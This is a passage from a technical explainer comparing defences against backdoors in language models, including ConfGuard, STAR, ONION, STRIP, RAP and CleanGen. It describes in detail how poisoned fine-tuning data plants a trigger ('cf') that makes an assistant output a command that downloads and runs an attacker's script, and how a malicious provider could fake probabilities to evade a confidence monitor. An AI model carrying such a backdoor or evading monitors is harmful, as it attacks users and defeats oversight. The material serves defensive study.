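# Confidence-based defences against language-model backdoors compared with earlier defences: what the tests show and what they omit

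## What is a language-model backdoor, and how is a defence scored?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its users expect. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the idea to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers. Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, after which the classifier put any image with the patch into the class they had chosen. In a language model, the trigger is text, which may be a word, a phrase, a sentence structure or a style of writing. The model responds to it with the target output, which is text that may be a fixed string or show a kind of behaviour such as rudeness.

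Most people who deploy a language model did not train it themselves. They download it, often with no way to see the training data, and *CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) says attackers exploit this. Many defences have been proposed, and *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on the subject, most of them about images. A newer kind of defence for language models, the confidence monitor, reads the probabilities that the model gives to its own words as it writes and raises an alarm when they stay abnormally high. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the leading example. Whether it beats the older defences depends a good deal on what each defence is for and what its score measures.

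### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Suppose a company wants an assistant that can run commands on its servers. It takes an existing model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further, on pairs of instructions and correct responses. An attacker who can tamper with this data picks some of the pairs, inserts the rare word "cf" into each instruction, and replaces each response with a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Fine-tuning makes each response more probable after its instruction. Because only the altered instructions contain "cf", the model learns to associate the command with that word, while the untouched pairs teach it to do its normal job. The finished assistant counts the files in a folder when asked how many there are, but outputs the download command if the same question contains "cf".

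The word in this example is one of five rare strings that Wang and colleagues used as triggers when testing ConfGuard. The command comes from *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024), which attacked three models built to act as agents. On the server task, the fine-tuned agents issued the command in 85 to 100% of triggered cases and in none of the clean ones.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker alters. If 1,000 out of 10,000 pairs carry the trigger and the command, the rate is 10%, as in the main ConfGuard tests. The BadAgent experiments used 50%. At 20%, the attack on the server task worked only 35% of the time with one of the two fine-tuning methods, though the attack on a web-navigation task worked over 90% of the time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the attack needed few malicious examples,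 at most 500, but that they made up half of the task data.

The running example is a dirty-label attack because the attacker rewrites the responses. In a clean-label attack, the altered examples keep their correct labels. According to NIST, these attacks usually need more poisoned examples but assume a more realistic attacker, one who can submit data without controlling how others label it.

The target output can also be a behaviour rather than a fixed string. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small models to answer questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, then planted the phrase "Quartz ledger:" as a trigger. When the phrase comes before the prompt, the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. The wording differs from question to question, so a defender has no single string to search for.

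### Token probability, greedy decoding and perplexity

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with four candidates. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The top-1 probability is the highest of these, 0.44. Under greedy decoding the model always picks the most likely token, here "all", adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same input always gives the same output.

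Jurafsky and Martin note that chat systems rarely use greedy decoding, because the text it produces tends to be dull and repetitive. Usually the software draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about a third of the time in the example. It may also apply a temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. In the same example, a temperature of 0.1 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95 without changing the model. If a monitor reads probabilities after that adjustment, a rule like "raise an alarm above 0.99" is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature. The ConfGuard tests used greedy decoding.

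Perplexity condenses the probabilities of a whole text into one number. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ it is

$$\text{PPL} = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})} \right)^{1/n}$$

If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the inverses multiply to 64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of that, about 2.8. Roughly, the model was as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. If all four probabilities were 0.99, the perplexity would be 1.01, close to the minimum of 1.

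Now put "cf" into the first text, and say the model gives it a probability of 0.0001 and the other tokens keep theirs. The perplexity of the five tokens is about 14.5. A jump of that size is what the older input filters look for: *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes high perplexity as a mark by which such filters pick out a likely trigger. A confidence monitor works at the other end of both the text and the scale. It looks at the answer, and there the suspicious sign is text that the model finds too predictable. (Perplexities from two models are only comparable if both split text into tokens in the same way.)

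### What a defence inspects

A defence can inspect the input before it reaches the model, and drop or flag a word like "cf". It can inspect the output, as ConfGuard does, regardless of what the trigger looks like. Or it can scan the whole model before anyone uses it. According to NIST, most existing mitigations were built for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern. Those cases are quite different from a chatbot whose trigger may be a style of prose.

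Scanners classify whole models, while the other two kinds of defence check individual inputs or outputs. A scanner's false alarm can therefore deprive someone of a usable model, whereas a false alarm from an input or output check means one user loses one answer. Scanners are also tested on much smaller samples. Khilar cites a leading scanner that detected 36 of 41 poisoned models with no false positives. Khilar's own method compares the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted version, without running the suspect model. It identified a trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, and a related detection test flagged none of six clean models. However, a scanner that wrongly flagged a third of all clean models would still pass six in a row nearly 9% of the time. These rates should not be compared directly with rates measured over thousands of inputs.

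### Scoring a detector

A detector gives a verdict on each case and leaves the answer alone. Suppose a test has 100 triggered inputs, on all of which the assistant writes the download command, and 100 clean ones. These results are invented for the arithmetic:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 triggered | 95 | 5 |
| 100 clean | 8 | 92 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of triggered cases that the detector flags, 95/100 or 0.95. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean cases that it wrongly flags, 8/100 or 0.08. Precision is the share of alarms that are right. There were 103 alarms and 95 were right, so precision is 0.92. F1 combines precision and TPR by taking their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

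$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.922 \times 0.95}{0.922 + 0.95} \approx 0.94$$

TPR and FPR are each computed from one row of the table, so they do not depend on the share of test inputs that carry the trigger, but precision and F1 do. The 0.92 above is high largely because half of the test inputs carry the trigger. It would be far lower in real traffic, where triggers are rare.

All four numbers also depend on where the defender sets the alarm threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes that dependence. The curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen triggered case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. For example, if two triggered answers score 14 and 8, and two clean answers score 9 and 3, the triggered answer scores higher in three of the four possible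 pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5. However, a deployed detector runs at one threshold at a time, and a high AUROC can go with a poor TPR at the FPR that a service could tolerate.

A trigger in the input does not always set off the backdoor. When Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard, they counted a case as a backdoor case only if the answer contained the complete target string. Their TPR is therefore the share of successful attacks that ConfGuard detected. This is a reasonable definition for a monitor that reads outputs, although it excludes inputs that contained the trigger but did not produce the complete string.

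### Scoring a repair, and why the two scores do not line up

A repair method tries to make the attack fail, and it doesn't have to report that an attack took place. Some methods repair the answer. CleanGen, for example, replaces suspicious tokens with tokens from a second model as the answer is generated. Others repair the model itself, for instance by fine-tuning it again on clean data or by removing some of its weights (pruning).

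A repair is usually scored by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. ASR measures the strength of the attack when there is no defence, and how much of the attack remains once a defence is applied. When the attacker's target is a fixed string, success can be checked by looking for that string, and *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) defines success as a match with the target. When the target is a kind of behaviour, the replies have to be judged. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) counts a rude reply as a success for one backdoor and a refusal without a valid reason for another, and treats a strong language model as a practical judge. A judge with a stricter standard for success would report a lower ASR for the same replies.

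ASR alone can also make a defence that ruins the model look successful, since a broken model carries out no attacks. In one of the tests by Li and colleagues, pruning followed by fine-tuning cut ASR from 0.20 to zero, but the model's score on MT-bench, a benchmark that grades answers out of ten, fell from 6.10 to 3.76. CleanGen also reached zero in that test and left the score at 6.09. A defence should therefore also be scored on ordinary use, either with a quality score like this one or with clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of the defence papers from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences reported ASR, but only about 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy.

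Can one set a detector with a TPR of 0.95 beside a repair with an ASR of 0.04? Not directly. For one thing, an alarm changes nothing until somebody acts on it. Suppose the backdoor fires on 80 of 100 triggered inputs, and the detector flags 76 of those 80, a TPR of 0.95. If the service ignores the alarms, ASR is still 0.80. If it blocks every flagged answer in time, four attacks get through and ASR is 0.04. In general, with TPR counted over the attacks that fired,

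$$\text{ASR}_{\text{after}} = \text{ASR}_{\text{before}} \times (1 - \text{TPR})$$

Unlike TPR, the final ASR thus depends on how strong the attack was to begin with, so comparing defences by final ASR alone can be misleading. In tests by Li and colleagues, a decoding method called speculative decoding reduced the ASR of a brand-promotion backdoor from 0.20 to 0.08, a 60% reduction. Pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced the ASR of a chat backdoor from 0.77 to 0.11, an 86% reduction. The second reduction was proportionally larger, even though it left a higher final ASR.

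If the starting ASR is known, the defences' scores on triggered inputs can at least be converted for comparison. I see no such conversion for clean inputs, where some defences cause users to lose answers and others slightly alter them. An FPR of 0.08 means that eight of every 100 ordinary users get an alarm or lose their answer. CleanGen raises no alarms, but it replaces fewer than 5% of the tokens in ordinary users' answers and lowers the MT-bench score by less than 0.05.

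To compare CleanGen with ConfGuard on the same scale, Wang and colleagues turned CleanGen into a detector by flagging a case whenever the repaired answer differed enough in meaning from the original. The resulting TPR and FPR depend on that rule as much as on the repair, since a harmless rewording of a clean answer can count as a false alarm.

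## How does monitoring confidence reveal a triggered answer?

In the running example, the fine-tuning data contains thousands of different correct responses and one repeated download command. ConfGuard relies on this difference. A model trained on one exact string thousands of times should assign very high probability to every token once it starts to write that string. A monitor could then recognise the string from those probabilities, even if the defender doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's goal.

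### From repetition to certainty

For each token in a training response, fine-tuning minimises the negative logarithm of the token's probability. This is 0.69 for a token at 0.5 and 0.01 for a token at 0.99, so the pressure on a token fades only once the model is nearly certain of it. An ordinary response exerts this pressure a handful of times. The attacker's string exerts it every time a poisoned example comes up, and Wang and colleagues count those occasions as

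$$F_p = |D| \times E \times \lambda$$

where $|D|$ is the number of training examples, $E$ the number of epochs (full passes through the data) and $\lambda$ the poisoning rate. With 10,000 examples, 3 epochs and a rate of 10%, the model sees the target 3,000 times, and it sees each clean example 3 times.

The same formula gives the counts for the actual experiments. SIQA contains multiple-choice questions about social situations, CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, and UltraChat is a collection of open-ended chats.

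| Dataset | Training examples | Epochs | Exposures to the target at 10% | Exposures to each clean example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA | 33,400 | 3 | 10,020 | 3 |
| UltraChat | 8,000 | 5 | 4,000 | 5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 9,740 | 2 | 1,948 | 2 |

Wang and colleagues call the result a sequence lock, meaning a long, unbroken run in which the model gives each token a probability close to 1. In ordinary text, such a run soon ends at a branch point, where a second token also has a substantial probability.

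To link repetition with certainty, Wang and colleagues cite *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) and say that a model is extremely likely to reproduce a sample it has seen 359 times. That figure comes from a single web address. Carlini and colleagues found a document in the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that listed many Reddit addresses, some of them repeatedly, and checked which ones GPT-2 could reproduce. The smallest version reproduced only the address with 359 copies, even with extra context and a more thorough search of possible continuations. Larger versions reproduced more. This favours ConfGuard's argument, because the models that Wang and colleagues attacked have seven or eight billion parameters, far more than the smallest GPT-2.

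Comparing 3,000 with 359 overstates the difference somewhat, though, because 359 is the number of copies in the data, while 3,000 is the number of copies multiplied by the number of epochs. Without the epochs, the comparison is 1,000 copies with 359, which still supports the point.

A bigger gap in the argument is that a model can memorise a string without being nearly certain of every token in it. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) confirmed that strings are easier to extract when the model is larger or the string is more frequent. It also found that drawing many random samples recovered more than greedy decoding did, and that the difference was larger for strings that occurred more often. A string that comes out only after many draws is in some sense memorised, but the model does not give each of its tokens a probability of 0.99. The older work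 therefore makes the sequence lock plausible but does not establish it. The direct evidence is how often ConfGuard catches attacks, which falls when the poisoning rate is low, as the argument predicts.

If seeing a text two to five times in training were enough to make the model unusually confident in it, ConfGuard would flag ordinary answers to questions from the training set. Wang and colleagues tested this on 2,000 random training examples from each dataset. With the download command as the target, ConfGuard flagged 5.14% of the training examples on UltraChat, against 5.27% of clean test inputs. The rate for training examples was slightly higher than for test inputs on SIQA (2.81% against 1.65%) and lower on CommonsenseQA (2.16% against 7.77%). There is no consistent sign that so few exposures have this effect.

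However, the frequency argument treats each clean response as a separate string, although every clean response in SIQA and CommonsenseQA consists of "The answer is" followed by the option. On SIQA, the model is therefore trained on those three words about 90,000 times, nine times as often as on the attacker's command. If repetition alone caused a sequence lock, the three words should produce a stronger one. They raise no alarm because the phrase is too short, which means that ConfGuard detects long fixed text, whether or not an attacker put it there. A company that trained its assistant to end every answer with the same long disclaimer would probably produce a sequence lock too.

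### The counting rule

The monitor is a counter that runs alongside the model and needs three settings: a probability threshold $P$, a length threshold $L$ and a maximum number of tokens $N$.

1. Set the counter to zero.
2. Read the most likely next token and its probability.
3. If the probability is above $P$, add one to the counter. Otherwise, reset it to zero.
4. If the counter is above $L$, report a backdoor and stop the answer.
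5. If the token is the marker that ends the answer, report a normal answer.
6. Otherwise return to step 2. After $N$ tokens, report a normal answer.

The default settings are $P = 0.99$, $L = 10$ and $N = 50$. The counter has to exceed ten, so an alarm requires eleven near-certain tokens in a row.

Suppose a user asks the server assistant how many files a folder contains, once with "cf" in the question and once without. The probabilities and token boundaries below are invented.

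| Step | Triggered answer | Top-1 probability | Counter | Clean answer | Top-1 probability | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wget | 0.982 | 0 | There | 0.740 | 0 |
| 2 | -q | 0.998 | 1 | are | 0.996 | 1 |
| 3 | http | 0.999 | 2 | 14 | 0.910 | 0 |
| 4 | :// | 0.999 | 3 | files | 0.995 | 1 |
| 5 | Your | 0.997 | 4 | in | 0.991 | 2 |
| 6 | source | 0.999 | 5 | the | 0.998 | 3 |
| 7 | / | 0.999 | 6 | folder | 0.780 | 0 |
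| 8 | tro | 0.998 | 7 | , | 0.550 | 0 |
| 9 | jan | 0.999 | 8 | not | 0.410 | 0 |
| 10 | .sh | 0.999 | 9 | counting | 0.930 | 0 |
| 11 | -O | 0.997 | 10 | sub | 0.670 | 0 |
| 12 | - | 0.999 | 11, alarm | folders | 0.999 | 1 |

The model's confidence in the first token of the command is just below the threshold, so the count starts one step later. The counter reaches ten at step 11, which is not quite enough, and the alarm is raised at step 12. At that point the model has not yet written the last part of the command, which would run the downloaded script in the shell. If the service stops the answer there, the script never runs. In the clean answer, the model's confidence is high for "in the" but lower for what follows, and the counter never exceeds three.

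Two limits follow directly from the rule. A target of ten tokens or fewer cannot set off the alarm by itself, however certain the model is. And with $N = 50$, the monitor never examines a target that begins on the sixtieth token. (In the tests this made no difference, since the model also stopped writing after 50 tokens.)

The tests used greedy decoding, but the rule can also work when the model samples tokens at random. If each of the command's fourteen tokens has a probability of 0.999, sampling at a temperature of 1 still reproduces the whole command 98.6% of the time. ConfGuard uses the top probability at each step, whichever token the model draws, so the count would be much the same.

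### Why a run and not an average

A simpler design would take the average confidence over the last ten tokens and raise an alarm when it is too high. The two rules differ in how they treat a single uncertain token. Take nine tokens at 0.999 and one at 0.95. Their joint probability is

$$0.999^9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.94$$

Ten tokens at exactly the 0.99 threshold have a joint probability of $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90. A test of joint probability would therefore flag a window in which the model gave a 5% chance to alternatives at one step, provided the other nine tokens had probabilities close to 1. The probability of that one token could fall to about 0.91 before the joint probability dropped below 0.90. ConfGuard instead resets its counter to zero at any token with a probability of 0.99 or less.

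Wang and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model, with the download command as the target. They used five kinds of trigger: rare words, a sentence structure, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. They call the second version perplexity, though what it compares with the threshold is the joint probability. In terms of perplexity as defined earlier, it flags any window below about 1.01. These are the averages over the five triggers, in per cent:

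| | SIQA TPR | SIQA FPR | UltraChat TPR | UltraChat FPR | CommonsenseQA TPR | CommonsenseQA FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken run | 99.43 | 1.65 | 99.30 | 5.27 | 97.00 | 7.77 |
| Windowed perplexity | 99.97 | 5.21 | 99.25 | 11.28 | 99.48 | 12.08 |

The run version produces fewer false alarms than the perplexity version on all three datasets, and fewer than a third as many on SIQA. Wang and colleagues conclude that consistency is the feature that best distinguishes backdoored output. The test doesn't establish this, because they gave both versions the same $P$ and $L$. Any ten tokens that all exceed 0.99 also have a joint probability above $0.99^{10}$, so the perplexity version must flag everything the run version flags, and more. It also missed only 0.5% of attacks on CommonsenseQA, against 3% for the run version. A fairer test would tighten the perplexity threshold until both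 versions caught the same share of attacks, then compare their false alarms. The run version might still produce fewer, but these figures don't show whether it would.

The detailed results also contain some oddities. For the Bible style on UltraChat, the perplexity version has an FPR of 1.28% and the run 4.90%, which should be impossible if both were applied to the same answers. Two triggers on UltraChat have identical perplexity results to two decimal places, and so do two on SIQA. The five FPRs for SIQA average 5.40%, not the reported 5.21%. These look like copying errors. Correcting them probably wouldn't reverse the ranking, but they make the exact size of the run's advantage less certain.

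### Monitors that measure a change in confidence

ConfGuard measures how confident the model is, while two other recent monitors measure how much that confidence depends on the input. The other two deal with different attacks.

Trap on Text is a monitor for multimodal models, which take an image and a question together. Rong, Huang and colleagues presented it at AAAI 2026 in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*. The trigger is in the image, for instance a small patch, and the target is a fixed reply such as "I can't answer this question." When the trigger is present, the model mostly ignores the question. Rong and colleagues traced this to the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the answer. In triggered cases, more attention went to the image.

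The monitor keeps the image, replaces every token of the question with a random one, and runs the model again. If the old and new answers share a phrase of some minimum length, the monitor treats the case as suspicious and compares the average entropy of the two answers. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and about 1.39 when four tokens share it equally. A clean model becomes less certain when given a nonsense question, so its entropy changes a good deal. If the change is below a threshold, the monitor reports a backdoor.

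On LLaVA, one of two models tested, this cut the ASR of a patch trigger from 98.66% to zero on a set of science questions, and accuracy on clean inputs went from 90.23% to 90.22%. At a poisoning rate of 1%, 4.77% of attacks still succeeded. Rong and colleagues also tested an attacker who varies the wording of the refusal, which should weaken the check for shared phrases. The defence still cut the ASR from 97.67% to 3.78%.

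Trap on Text does not carry over easily to the backdoors that ConfGuard targets, where the trigger is in the text. Replacing the whole question at random would destroy "cf" along with everything else, so the model would behave normally on the second run and its answer would change just as it does in a clean case. The method also needs a second answer for each input and the full probability distribution at each step to compute the entropy.

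*STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses backdoors that leave the model's weights unchanged. The attacker puts the trigger and some examples of faulty reasoning into the prompt or system instructions, and the model follows the pattern to a wrong answer. The reasoning reads fluently, so there is little for a filter that looks for odd text to detect. However, the model would rarely produce that reasoning without the manipulated prompt.

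STAR therefore computes two probabilities for every token $r_t$ of the reasoning, one with the input $x$ and one without it, and adds up the differences:

$$s_t = \log P(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) - \log P(r_t \mid r_{<t})$$

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + s_t - k)$$

Here $r_{<t}$ stands for the reasoning up to that point. The constant $k$, set to 2, is subtracted from the running total at each step, so only a persistent difference builds up. STAR skips the first ten tokens, where the probability without the input is unstable, and raises an alarm when the total passes 8.5. If a token has a probability of 0.9 with the input and 0.001 without it, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.8, so the total rises by 4.8. A second such token takes it to 9.6 and sets off the alarm. A token with a probability of 0.995 with the input and 0.9 without it adds only 0.1 before $k$ is subtracted, so it does not raise the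 total. ConfGuard would count that token towards a sequence lock, whereas STAR discounts text that is predictable without the input, which helps it avoid false alarms on stock phrases.

Park and colleagues tested STAR on four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, using five sets of reasoning problems. On the two smallest models, its AUROC was always close to 1. The fixed threshold of 8.5 was less reliable. For one attack on Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, the AUROC on a set of mathematics problems was 0.9997, but F1 at that threshold was only 0.61. The scores separated triggered from clean cases almost perfectly, but the threshold was wrong for that attack. STAR also needs the complete answer and one extra pass through the model, so it cannot interrupt a command halfway as ConfGuard can.

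Park and colleagues did not test STAR on backdoors trained into a model's weights, though they expect the same pattern. There is reason to doubt this when the backdoor has a fixed target. A model that has learned the download command from thousands of examples may well complete it from the first few tokens with or without the trigger. Both probabilities would then be high, and their difference would be near zero. The large difference would come at the start of the command, which STAR ignores if the command opens the answer.

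### Who can read the probabilities

ConfGuard needs one probability per token. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes it practical for ordinary users as well as providers, because most commercial services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens through their API, the interface programs use to query the model. They describe two settings. In the first, a provider that has trained on outside data or deployed someone else's model runs the monitor on its own servers. In the second, the provider is the attacker. Its model responds to a common word such as "Trump" with slanted text, and a user runs the monitor to detect this.

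For the second setting, the claim about APIs was more accurate in 2025 than it is now. Google added "logprobs", the logarithms of the token probabilities, to Gemini in July 2025, when *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that requests for logprobs stopped working on two Gemini 3 models on the day of the post. Another developer, J_Kvt, reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that they were missing from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash but still available on the older 2.5 Flash. The reply on Google's forum was that this is intended and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs.

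Whether OpenAI provides log probabilities depends on the model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave them out of any request in which the model reasons before it answers. Developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so the restriction need not apply to those models, but they cannot switch it off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2, released in November, announced no change to these limits.

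Some older OpenAI models are more open. Developers compared several in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, and got probabilities from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. Requests for two or more alternatives per token often caused a server error, but a request for the single likeliest token worked, and ConfGuard needs no more than that. (A user would have to convert the threshold: a probability of 0.99 corresponds to a log probability of about −0.01.)

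The evidence for Claude is older, dating from September 2025. Anthropic's documentation for developers who connect to Claude through OpenAI's software then listed the logprobs field as ignored, so a request that included it would go through but return no probabilities.

Users cannot run ConfGuard on the strongest Google and OpenAI models covered here, though they can on some smaller or older ones. The other two monitors need more information from the model. Trap on Text needs the full probability distribution, and STAR needs the probability of a given text with the prompt removed. Park and colleagues accept that, for closed models, STAR is mainly a tool for the provider, though they see some potential in the partial probabilities that certain services return.

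None of this affects people who run a downloaded model on their own machines, since they can read every probability the model produces. They are also the people most exposed to the attack in the running example. A user who suspects the provider is in a weaker position, both because the feature is disappearing and because the probabilities come from the same server as the answer. A provider that planted a backdoor could also alter the probabilities it sends. For instance, it could report 0.97 at every tenth token to keep the counter from ever reaching eleven.

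## How do the earlier defences work?

Defences older than ConfGuard also used probabilities. They measure how probable the user's text is, how much probability a classifier gives its chosen label, or how much two models' predictions for the next token differ. The earliest protect classifiers, which choose one label from a short list, and this limits how well they work on a model that writes free text.

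### Defences for classifiers: ONION, STRIP and RAP

ONION deletes suspicious words from the input before the model reads it. In the example given earlier, adding "cf" to a short text raised its perplexity from 2.8 to 14.5. ONION makes the same comparison in reverse. GPT-2 computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole input, then the perplexity $p_i$ of the input without its $i$-th word, and the word's suspicion score is the difference:

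$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

In that example, "cf" scores 11.7. ONION removes every word that scores above a threshold and passes on the rest. It needs no access to the suspect model.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested ONION on classifiers for film reviews, tweets and news articles. It cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 56 percentage points on average and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. In one attack on film reviews, ONION found about three quarters of the trigger words. It also deleted roughly one ordinary word in every two sentences, with little effect on accuracy. From one review, it removed both the trigger "mn" and the harmless word "screen".

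STRIP checks whether the output still depends on the rest of the input. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, designed it for image classifiers and overlaid other pictures on the image under test. Later that year Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, extended it to text and audio. The text version makes many copies of the input, replaces a different selection of words in each, and runs the classifier on all of them. For each copy it computes the entropy of the prediction,

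$$H = -\sum_i y_i \log_2 y_i$$

where $y_i$ is the probability of class $i$, and adds up the results. Swapping words in a clean review tends to make the classifier less sure. If the review contains a trigger, the classifier stays sure for as long as the trigger survives, so a low total raises the alarm. With the threshold set to reject 3% of clean inputs, STRIP missed 1.1% of triggered texts on average. Trap on Text, the multimodal monitor described above, works on much the same principle.

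*RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) also perturbs the input, but it needs only two predictions. The defender takes a rare word such as "mb" and adjusts its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, until adding the word to a clean input lowers the probability of one chosen label by a set amount, such as 0.1. The defender then adds the word to each input that receives this label and runs the classifier again. If the probability hardly changes, something else in the input is probably keeping it high, and RAP reports a trigger. The defender must be able to edit the model, and must either guess which label an attacker would want, such as "not spam" in a mail filter, or prepare a separate test for each label.

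Yang and colleagues compared the three methods on BERT, a language model from 2018 that they used as a classifier. They set each method to give about 1% false alarms. The table shows the percentage of triggered inputs that each one missed, as a range over the datasets and attacks:

| | Sentiment, rare-word trigger | Sentiment, sentence trigger | Toxicity, rare-word trigger | Toxicity, sentence trigger |
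|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 1.1–48.0 | 1.4–31.0 | 10.8–87.9 | 29.9–82.8 |
| ONION | 3.5–7.7 | 99.2–100 | 27.2–55.9 | 93.6–98.7 |
| RAP | 0–0.5 | 0–1.4 | 0–9.7 | 0–0.1 |

ONION misses almost every sentence trigger because a natural sentence reads fluently, and deleting one of its words barely changes the perplexity. It does worse on toxicity than on sentiment because insults, like trigger words, are often rare. ONION deletes both, and the classifier then labels the remaining text inoffensive. STRIP's results are partly due to the design of the test. Yang and colleagues inserted a single trigger word or sentence, but they say STRIP's designers expected several trigger words. If STRIP replaces the only trigger word, the input looks clean.

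These results are at least five years old and come from small classifiers. STRIP and RAP are hard to apply to a chatbot because they watch the probabilities of a fixed list of labels, which a chatbot does not have. ONION is easier to apply because it handles only the input. It needs 201 perplexity calculations for a 200-word input, which makes it slow, but the helper model that does them can be tiny. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) ran ONION with the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, while the models in the ConfGuard tests have seven or eight billion.

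### Working back from the answer to the question

Free text is also a problem for any defence that perturbs the input and watches for a change in the output. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a dialogue model that answered "what 's your name?" with "David" and "what is your name?" with "John". Both replies are fine, but their meanings differ, so such a defence would flag a harmless question.

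Their solution was to train a second model on clean data with inputs and outputs swapped. It gives the backward probability $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the input $x$ given the output $y$. "David" and "John" both suggest that somebody asked for a name, so the backward probability is similar for the two. The suspicion score is

$$\text{Score}(x) = \frac{1}{|x|} \left| \log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x' \mid y') \right|$$

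where $x'$ is a slightly altered input, $y'$ is the answer to it, and $|x|$ is the length of the input. Take the server assistant and the question about files. With "cf" in the question, $y$ is the download command, from which nobody would guess that the user had asked for a number of files. If the alteration removes "cf", $y'$ is an ordinary answer, which makes the question easy to guess. The two logarithms then differ widely.

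The backward model is an auxiliary model that the defender needs clean data to train, although the paper presents its defences as needing no auxiliary model. On two translation datasets, the method caught 88 to 98% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 1 to 14% of clean ones, while ONION caught 52 to 97% and wrongly flagged 4 to 48%. The hardest case was a clean-label attack with no inserted trigger. On dialogue, the method caught 86% of those attacks but wrongly flagged 17% of clean inputs.

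These tests covered two types of target unlike the long download command. In translation, the target was a fixed phrase of about four tokens, too short to set off ConfGuard's default counter. In dialogue, the target was any offensive reply, and the training data contained more than 134,000 different ones. However, Sun and colleagues poisoned the training data heavily, with one malicious example for every two clean ones.

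### CleanGen: comparing two models

CleanGen also uses a second model, and repairs the answer as it goes. The second model, which Li and colleagues call the reference model, receives the same input and the same partial answer as the suspect model. For each token $x_t$ that the suspect model writes, CleanGen computes the suspicion score

$$s_t = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}{P^{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}$$

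The numerator is the suspect model's probability for the token, the denominator is the reference model's, and $x_{1:t-1}$ stands for everything before the token, including the user's input. The threshold is 20 and the look-ahead $k$ is four tokens. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The suspect model writes the next four tokens.
2. The reference model processes all four in one pass, which gives its probability for each.
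3. CleanGen goes through the scores in order and keeps each token that scores below 20.
4. At the first token that scores 20 or more, it discards that token and those after it, and the reference model supplies a replacement.
5. The suspect model continues from the corrected text.

Suppose the server assistant, with "cf" in the question, begins its answer with "wget" at a probability of 0.98, and the reference model gives that token 0.0001. The score is 9,800, so the reference model chooses another first word, perhaps "There". The suspect model then has to continue a sentence that begins with "There", which makes the command less likely. If the command comes up again later, the same check applies. (The probabilities here are invented.)

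Since no probability can exceed 1, a token can score 20 only if the reference model gives it a probability of 0.05 or less, so high confidence in the suspect model is never enough by itself. If both models give "the" a probability of 0.99 after "in", the token scores 1, though ConfGuard would add it to its count. A token with a probability of 0.3 in the suspect model and 0.01 in the reference model scores 30, but ConfGuard would reset its counter there. CleanGen can therefore act on a backdoor that changes the tone of an answer and has no fixed wording.

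Li and colleagues tested CleanGen in 2024 on five backdoors in seven-billion-parameter models built on the first two generations of Meta's Llama. MT-bench is the ten-point quality score introduced earlier, and the last column gives the time per token relative to the undefended model.

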